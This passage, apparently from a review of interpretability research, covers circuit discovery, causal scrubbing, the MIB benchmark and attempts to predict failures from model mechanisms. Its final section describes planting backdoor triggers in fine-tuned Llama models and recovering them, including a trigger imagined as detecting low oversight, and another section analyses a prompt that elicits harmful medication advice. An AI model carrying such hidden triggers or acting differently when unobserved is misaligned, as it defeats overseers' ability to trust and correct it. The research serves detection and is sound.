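4. Repeat this for many sentences and compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

If the four heads also pass on the name itself, the later heads will now receive a signal to avoid "Bob", which does not help them avoid "John". Performance should fall, and the researchers would know that their hypothesis is incomplete. A faithfulness test would not reveal this, because it leaves the four heads' activations unchanged. The full procedure also swaps the inputs to each component, working back towards the text.

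Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced. In both cases, the tests led the team to refine its explanation. But a hypothesis can pass because it is vague. A hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire input doesn't allow any activations to be exchanged between inputs, so the test can't refute it. Passing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows researchers to exchange more activations.

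Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis as special cases of one theory, causal abstraction. In this theory, a simple algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

### A benchmark for finding circuits

Papers on circuit discovery used different tasks and ablations, which made their methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) to make comparison easier. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering science questions from ARC, an existing test. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

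In the circuit part of the benchmark, a method ranks a model's components or edges by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from this ranking, replaces activations outside each circuit with those from a second prompt, and plots faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 does better than the full model on the first score but has an error of 0.3 on the second. It may outperform the model because it lacks the heads that lower the right answer's logit.

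The methods compared include direct patching of edges, several kinds of attribution patching, methods that learn an on/off switch for each edge, and methods that trace the flow of information without patching. Attribution patching and learned switches did best, and a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients had the highest average score. Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a particular concept in a model's activations. A supervised method did best on this part, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain entries of the activation vector.

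*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well in a later competition on the benchmark, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used gradient scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise method that learns switches.

The benchmark can show that one method finds smaller faithful circuits than another, but not that a circuit is specific to its task or that no other circuit would do as well. Several papers from 2026 suggest that neither is safe to assume.

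### Does a task's circuit belong to that task?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts are important on every prompt of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others. They studied six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, questions about colours, and the easy and hard sets of ARC. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

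For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores as the prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLPs, so a prompt's circuit contains about 23 of them, and a consistency of 88 per cent means that about 20 are in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

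They ran the experiment with whole heads and MLPs as nodes and again with single neurons, using two attribution methods:

| Nodes and attribution method | Consistency (median) | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

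Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but they are nearly interchangeable between tasks. For example, removing the circuit for science questions would damage addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

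This is partly because all six tasks rely on the same large MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits share 17 components, and 14 of these are MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani point out that such reuse may be a strength, since general-purpose parts could help the model handle new tasks. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to explain addition in particular. Addition was the only task with a clearly separate mechanism. Ablating components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on other tasks.

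The low consistency of neuron circuits may be partly due to their size. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is 23,000 to 35,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to reproduce subject–verb agreement. Most neurons in such a large circuit may have tiny effects and vary from prompt to prompt by chance. Li and Subramani still found much less reuse among neurons than among heads and MLPs when they kept only 1 per cent, but that is more than 2,000 neurons.

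The attribution method affected which components a circuit contained more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and MLPs, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. In a related result from *GKnow* (2026), which studies how Llama and Olmo models predict gender, a circuit found on predictions from stereotypes was more faithful on predictions from pronouns than the circuit found on the pronoun predictions themselves.

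### Different circuits with equal scores

Chen, Jin and colleagues asked whether one task can have several circuits with little in common. They used a method that learns a switch for each edge in GPT-2 small and sets the switched-off edges to zero. Once they had one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

loss = error on the task + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap with earlier circuits

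where the λ values set the weight of each term.

On the indirect-object task, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their combined total. On eight other standard tasks, pairs of circuits had accuracies above 91 per cent and overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent. Across 20 searches on the indirect-object task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Without the overlap penalty, circuits from 20 random starting points still had only 20 edges in common.

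Chen and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If each edge adds roughly its own amount to the output, many sets of edges will have nearly the same total. For example, if four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both give 5, though the two sets have no edges in common. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so the number of possible sets is enormous. Small differences in the total don't matter as long as the right name still scores higher.

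They distinguish this from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which take over only when other heads fail. They think the different circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their own figures complicate this. With the first circuit removed and every other edge left on, accuracy was 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing randomly between two names. Yet the edges left on included 93 per cent of the second circuit, which is perfectly accurate when it runs alone. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In both cases, the model could not fall back on the second circuit if the first were removed.

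The standard of success also matters. These circuits only had to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues, using another method, found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 per cent when circuits had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but by only 6 per cent when just the right answer counted. A stricter standard leaves fewer alternatives, though still more than one. Chen and colleagues think it also makes the method keep edges that have nothing to do with the task.

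The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were more than 90 per cent accurate on their own, and a chain of 3 edges reached 86.7 per cent. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP to one head in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. The chain may work by counting. With all its other inputs at zero, the head has no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly and suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. This would be a different way of solving the task from the one Wang and colleagues described.

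Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one from the whole model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. This difference is hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain and removing one edge already breaks it.

### Different parts, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits that look different also compute different things. They used a copying task in which the model must predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five token sets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

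The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but further tests gave little evidence that the models process rare words separately. Edges found in only one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no reliable difference. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

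Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variety to redundancy. When several routes carry the same information, ACDC has to drop some of them, and small differences in the prompts determine which. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The tiny intersections in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* do not necessarily count against this approach, because that paper counted only edges present in all 20 runs, and even those few edges accounted for most of the task performance. The results for copying cover only connections between whole components, so the model could still treat rare words differently at the level of features.

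### Several mechanisms behind one average

Circuit discovery normally averages attribution scores over all the prompts in a dataset, which assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seems to perform by different mechanisms. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to recall what one box contains. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits made of the top 5 per cent of edges.

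| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. One cannot tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms, but 15 per cent of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a task has a single mechanism.

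The same may be true within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other. In 86, only one variant's circuit worked for the other, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first item but 0.27 on the eighth.

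To address this, they group the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which edges have high attribution scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find one circuit for each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked for the other variant, although they had told the algorithm how many clusters to form. Four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two when they split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

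### Tracing each prompt

A more radical response is to trace every prompt separately and compare the results. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method that explains why attention heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs leave out. Before normalisation, the strength of a head's attention from token d to an earlier token e is

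A(d, e) = Σ σₖ · (x_d · uₖ) · (vₖ · x_e)

where x_d and x_e are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens. Each k is a channel that compares something at d, read along the direction uₖ, with something at e, read along vₖ, and σₖ is the channel's strength. The method ranks what each earlier component writes into each channel, removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to e, and treats the removed ones as the cause. It then repeats the process for the attention heads among them.

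For sentences with indirect objects, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover head responds to that signal. When the answer is the first name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, the signal can't identify it, and the name mover head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Pythia 160M's circuits instead fell into groups based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

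This agrees with a result from Chen and colleagues. When they banned the three-edge chain, they couldn't find a good circuit for all indirect-object prompts, but they found one for each name order. So what researchers call the indirect-object circuit seems to combine at least two mechanisms that share some heads.

Tracing each prompt separately also has limitations. Franco and colleagues do not trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, and they use a language model to label the signals. By their statistical test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

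### What non-uniqueness means for new inputs

A circuit explanation can be useful for prediction even if it isn't unique. If two circuits gave the same output on every possible input, a researcher could use either one to predict the model's behaviour. But researchers compare circuits on a limited set of prompts, and two circuits that agree on those may differ on others. For example, each name occurs twice in "When Mary and John went to Mary's house, John gave a drink to". If the three-edge chain works by counting, it should not clearly favour either name, whereas a circuit that uses other cues might still output "Mary". Running the whole model on sentences like this would show which circuit predicts its behaviour better. Predicting the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is a stricter test than another faithfulness score on familiar ones.

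A circuit is weaker evidence for claims that a model will not do something. Even a faithful circuit identifies only one set of parts that can produce a behaviour. The behaviour may persist when those parts are disabled, or arise in another way. Averaging attribution scores across prompts can also hide parts that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose an edge scores 5 on the one prompt in 1,000 that contains a trigger, and 0 on the rest. Its average score is 0.005, so it ranks far below an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt. The resulting circuit could be faithful on average and still leave out the part that responds to the trigger.

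## Does knowing the mechanism help predict which inputs go wrong?

Researchers used descriptions of neurons to predict a network's mistakes before language models could write such descriptions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied ResNet-18, an image classifier that names the kind of scene in a photograph, such as a corridor or a swimming hole. They had a set of photographs in which people had marked about 1,100 concepts, including objects and colours. For each of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output, a program searched for a combination of these concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that matched the places where the neuron was most active. It scored each formula by

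score = area where the formula holds and the neuron is active / area where at least one of these is true

If a neuron is active on 100 patches, its formula holds on 120, and 60 patches are in both groups, the score is 60/160, or 0.375. The formula for one neuron was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

These neurons connect directly to the output, so the weight from a neuron to a class shows whether the neuron's activity makes that class more probable. The neuron for water that isn't blue had a large positive weight to "swimming hole", which suggested that the classifier would fail to recognise a swimming hole with blue water. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph blue, the classifier labelled it "grotto" instead. Other networks trained on the same photographs often made the same mistake, so it probably comes from the training data. Another neuron had a positive weight to "clean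 room" but was also active on igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor made ResNet-18 classify it as "clean room", but this didn't work on all the other networks.

Mu and Andreas did the same with a small text model that classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody". Its weights were 0.047 to "contradicts", −0.053 to "neither" and −0.117 to "follows". At an activation of 10 (an invented number), the neuron would raise the score for "contradicts" by 1.64 relative to "follows" and by 1.00 relative to "neither". The model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct label became "neither", but the model predicted "contradicts".

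These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas don't report how often such predictions fail. Pasted objects that were too small had no effect. The best formulas for the image neurons scored only 0.099 on average, so even a rough description can be enough to find a mistake. But it can't rule out other mistakes, because a formula can't include a concept that nobody has marked in the photographs. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that a network doesn't encode a concept.

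### Explaining, ranking and generating

Knowledge of a mechanism can help with failures in three ways, and each needs its own kind of test:

- **Explaining a known failure.** Researchers know that an input goes wrong and look for the parts of the network responsible. They can test the explanation by changing those parts, but this doesn't show what will happen on other inputs.
- **Ranking given inputs by risk.** Someone supplies the inputs, and a score based on the mechanism puts them in order. The score should separate failures from successes on inputs that nobody used to design it.
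- **Generating an unseen failing input.** Researchers use the mechanism to write a new input and state in advance how the model will fail. A fair test compares the result with inputs written by people who don't know the mechanism.

Mu and Andreas generated failing inputs. Gao and colleagues did too, using the bracket-counting circuit in their small code model to predict that the model would misjudge long nested lists. The most systematic evidence from a larger language model concerns ranking.

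### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether an answer from Llama 3 8B Instruct is right. They assume that a model that consistently gets a type of question right has a systematic mechanism for doing so. If that mechanism doesn't work normally on a new prompt, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

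One task is a version of the indirect-object task. The model must complete text such as "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the shop. Tom decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once. A simple algorithm would determine whether the answer is the first or the second name, then output the name in that position. Its one intermediate variable, the position, has two possible values.

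To find where Llama represents this variable, the team used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for directions in the residual stream along which copying information from one prompt to another changes the answer as the algorithm implies. If r is the vector in the prompt that receives the copy, and r′ is the vector in the other prompt, the new vector is

r(new) = (I − P)r + Pr′

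where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. For the position variable, the method worked best around layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

The team's main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these directions to check a new prompt. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the answer. If the answer is "Anna", the position should be "first".
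2. Choose an ordinary prompt that the model gets right, such as one in which Mary and John are working and Mary gives something away. The answer there is "John", the second name.
3. Copy the position information from the new prompt into the ordinary one. The answer should change to "Mary", the first name.
4. Repeat this with other ordinary prompts. The score is the share of them in which the model gives the expected answer.

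If 19 of 20 ordinary prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.95. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model didn't represent the position clearly and may have reached "Anna" in some other way. Using many ordinary prompts averages out the effects of particular names and places.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on ordinary prompts to read the variable's value from the same directions, and its score is the probability of the likeliest value. For example, if the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.55 and "second" 0.45, the score is 0.55, and there is more reason to doubt the model's answer than if "first" had received 0.97. Scoring an input takes no extra runs on other prompts, and it can be done before the model has produced an answer.

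Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which helps when failures are rare. A short program could find the right name in this task without looking inside the model, so the methods matter more for tasks where no such program exists. This task is still a useful test because its mechanism is well understood.

### Results on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. They altered the prompts for each in two ways that made the model less accurate but left the task the same. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 27 percentage points. The table covers one alteration for each task:

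- In the indirect-object task, Chinese names replaced common American ones.
- In a task about whether a price lies between two others, the currency symbol changed.
- In a task about which country a city is in, both worked examples in the prompt came from Suriname.
- In multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU, an extra option claimed that A was the right answer.
- In the last task, the model's instructions told it to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, and an answer was wrong if it revealed that a passage came from them. The altered prompt worded the question differently.

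They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline that ignore what causes the answer. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens it produces. The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers. One probe used activations at the last token of the prompt, a common choice, and another used activations that play no part in the algorithm.

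The measure is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell shows the result on ordinary prompts, then on altered ones. The confidence figures are the best of four versions.

| Task | Confidence | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
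| Indirect object | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Price range | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Country of a city | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| Exam questions | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

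On ordinary prompts, the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks, but counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 cases with altered prompts. Value probing was less reliable and sometimes did worse than confidence.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing the right activations to probe. With Chinese names, a probe trained on the position variable's activations scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for the probe on the last token. But activations that strongly affect the answer don't always predict mistakes. Some in early layers were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

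In the task about countries, harder prompts made confidence a much worse predictor but barely affected counterfactual simulation. With worked examples from Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation did about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

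This is good evidence that a known mechanism can help rank new inputs, because the team fitted the methods on ordinary prompts only. But researchers must already know roughly how the model does the task. For exam questions, they knew how it selects an option but not how it solves problems in algebra or law, and the model's confidence did about as well as their methods on ordinary prompts. The Harry Potter task is the closest to misbehaviour, because the model fails by disregarding an instruction. On that task, rewording the question lowered the score for counterfactual simulation to 0.772.

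Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a separate run for every ordinary prompt in the comparison. The team didn't try it on a model with 70 billion parameters for that reason. It can only start once the model has answered the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't help find which prompts to try.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a threshold catches 80 per cent of wrong answers but also flags 20 per cent of right ones. In a balanced test, 80 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 wrong answers. The threshold catches 80 of them and flags 1,980 right ones, so only about 4 per cent of flagged answers are wrong.

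### When a name is familiar but the fact is not

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

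Interventions supported most of this account. When the team activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed them in the question about Jordan, Haiku's replies sometimes suggested uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the graph probably captures only part of the mechanism.

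The account predicts that the model will invent answers when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested fact. The name suppresses the default refusal, so the model guesses. For example, when the team asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. For a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

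This case fits the prediction, but it is one example of a mistake the team already knew about. A stronger test would be to ask the model for obscure facts about many famous and many unknown people. If the prediction is right, the model should make up answers more often about the famous people on questions it can't answer.

An earlier study has broader evidence about how models recognise names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest. They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by

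separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of known entities and 10 per cent of unknown ones has a separation of 0.8, the difference between the two rates. For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. The team chose features that separated the two groups well for all four types of entity. The feature for known entities was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown entities was active on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

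Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities less often. The experiment didn't measure whether the models would give false answers about the songs.

They also steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly every time. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, while removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights reduced them a lot. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

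These features could help rank questions by how familiar the model is with their subject, but familiarity doesn't quite capture the risk in the Karpathy case, where the model recognizes the subject but may not know the answer. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model can supply two facts about it, even if it doesn't know the one in the question. They also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, which are closer to what a warning system would need.

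### Variants of one harmful prompt

Invented facts are common enough to study directly. *ADAG* examines a rarer failure, in which one prompt sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous advice about medication. Earlier researchers had found the prompt with an automated search and measured an elicitation rate of 5.5 per cent. They also tested 150 variants with similar meanings, whose rates ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent.

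To find out why the rates differed so much, *ADAG* traced a circuit for each variant, starting from the last token before the response. It sorted the neurons into 20 supernodes, described each one automatically, and compared its attribution with the elicitation rate across the variants. For a supernode of 13 neurons active on the word "pills", the correlation was −0.70, so variants where it contributed more tended to elicit harmful advice less often. For a supernode of 23 neurons active on the word "ridiculous", the correlation was +0.71. Squaring these correlations gives about 0.5, so each supernode accounts for about half of the variation in the rates, though the variation they account for may largely overlap.

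The team steered each supernode on the original prompt to test whether it caused the behaviour, because correlation alone doesn't show this. They sampled 50 responses per setting, and a language model judged whether each was harmful. Without steering, 28 per cent of responses were judged harmful.

| Supernode's label | Correlation with the rate | Harmful responses when ablated | Harmful responses when doubled |
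|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| advice safety refusal | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |
| medical safety disclaimers | −0.71 | 44% | 36% |
| not[medication recall advice] | +0.67 | 40% | 22% |

The percentages are uncertain by about 6 points either way. Steering the "pills" and "ridiculous" supernodes had large effects in the directions their correlations suggested. The other three show why steering was necessary. "Advice safety refusal" had the strongest correlation, but the rate rose whether the team ablated it or doubled it. Its label is misleading, since larger contributions from it were associated with more harmful advice. Steering the last supernode in the table had effects opposite to those its correlation suggested.

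Some of the steering effects may come from general disruption. When the "pills" supernode was ablated, 21 per cent of responses were incoherent, and when the "ridiculous" supernode was doubled, 13 per cent were, compared with 5 per cent without steering. The team also used a different judge from the original study, which helps explain why the rate of undesired behaviour without steering was 28 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent. The rates under steering therefore can't be compared directly with those for the 150 variants.

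The larger limitation is that the team already knew the variants and their rates when it looked for supernodes that matched them. The result explains a pattern in known failures, with support from steering, but doesn't forecast what a new prompt will do. To test whether the supernodes can rank prompts, researchers could choose supernodes using 100 of the variants and predict the order of the remaining 50. A harder test would use medication prompts that are not variants of this one.

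To find new failures, researchers would have to use the mechanism to predict which wording causes them. The supernode active on "ridiculous" suggests that this word makes harmful advice more likely. Researchers could write new prompts with and without the word, predict which will produce harmful advice more often, and include other critical words for comparison. The word might matter only in combination with the rest of the original prompt.

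If attribution predicted how often new prompts lead to harmful responses, it could save a lot of sampling, because researchers can trace a prompt's circuit without the model producing a harmful response. But the correlations come from variants whose rates researchers had already measured by sampling, and they may not hold for prompts where harmful responses are too rare to measure this way.

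## Can a model's internals reveal the trigger of a planted behaviour?

Nobody has a complete list of the prompts that lead Llama to give harmful medical advice. If a method found ten new ones, researchers couldn't tell whether it had found most of them or almost none. They can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour. They train a model to respond in a particular way whenever its input contains a trigger, ask someone who doesn't know the trigger to find it, and compare the answer with the real trigger. They can also run the same method on models without a planted trigger and count the false alarms.

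The difficulty of finding a trigger depends on what the investigator knows at the start. Someone might suspect that a model writes insecure code in certain situations and want to know which ones. Someone who has downloaded a model from a public website may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Researchers who know both can trace how the trigger produces the behaviour, which helps explain why methods for finding triggers work or fail.

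### A known response and an unknown topic

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers knowing only the behaviour. They chose triggers that are topics or situations, such as the year being 2028, and left out arbitrary strings such as "abc123". They argue that topics are closer to the conditions that might lead a model to misbehave without anyone having planned it, such as detecting that oversight is low. A topic may also be easier to recover, because the model probably computes something about it while producing its response.

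Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned, each with its own topic and fixed response. The table shows how often each version gave its response to 100 new prompts without the trigger and 100 with it.

| Trigger | Planted response | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
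| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

Their two main methods start from ordinary prompts without the trigger and look for a change in the model's activations that would make it give the planted response. Both then use sparse autoencoder features to interpret that change.

The simpler method uses gradients. For each ordinary prompt, the team calculated a loss L that is high when the model gives the planted response a low probability. They took the derivative of L with respect to the activations at one layer and averaged it over the user's tokens and over all the prompts. If g is this average and d is a feature's direction, then

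score = d · g

The score estimates how much the loss would change per unit of the feature added. Suppose a fruit feature scores −0.3 and a sport feature scores −0.01. Adding 0.1 units of the fruit feature would lower the loss by about 0.03, while adding the same amount of the sport feature would lower it by about 0.001, so fruit is the better guess for the trigger.

Like attribution patching, this estimate holds only for small changes. The second method makes the change and measures the result. It learns a steering vector δ, which is a weighted sum of feature directions:

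δ = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

It chooses the weights v to minimise

L(δ) + λ(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

where L(δ) is the loss on the planted response with δ added to the activations, and λ sets the price of using features. Without the second term, the method could force the response with a mixture of hundreds of features that nobody could interpret. Suppose λ is 0.1. A vector that uses one feature at strength 4 and reaches a loss of 0.5 costs 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A vector that uses 50 features at strength 0.2 and reaches a loss of 0.3 costs 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so the method prefers the single feature.

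Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The two features with the best gradient scores were about fruit and harvests, even when the team supplied only the words "I won't answer". The steering vectors also consisted of features for berries, nuts and the like. The team dropped an earlier type of method, which looks for any change with large effects on later layers and needs no target response, because it failed on this model.

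The combination of fruit and snow sports was harder to find with gradients, probably because adding a little of one topic does nothing while the other is missing. With neutral prompts, the top features concerned snow or were irrelevant. With prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. Both topics were among the three strongest features of the learned steering vector.

Hua designed the astrology model as a blind test in which Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin got a short list of features. One was for astrological signs and another for personal connections and divine guidance, but others were for medical conditions, email and the word "usher". The list narrowed his search to a few topics. He then generated prompts that combined them, checked which ones set off the response, and correctly identified the trigger.

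### Failures on less artificial behaviours

Qin and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The model then sometimes warned users about bananas, and the team tried to recover the trigger, peanuts, from the warning. The gradient method gave features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming syntax. The learned steering vectors made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the vectors' top features concerned peanuts. Anyone who read the steered responses could have learned the trigger, so the failure here was in interpreting the vectors.

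The team also tried factual recall in a model they hadn't fine-tuned. They used 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover the topic of Mars. The gradient method listed a feature for Martian minerals among the top ten at one of three layers, next to features for killing and biblical characters. The steering vectors made the model name the two moons, but again without any recognisable Mars feature. The team also failed to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am". They had not checked whether adding Mars features makes Llama name these moons. If it doesn't, no method of this kind could have succeeded.

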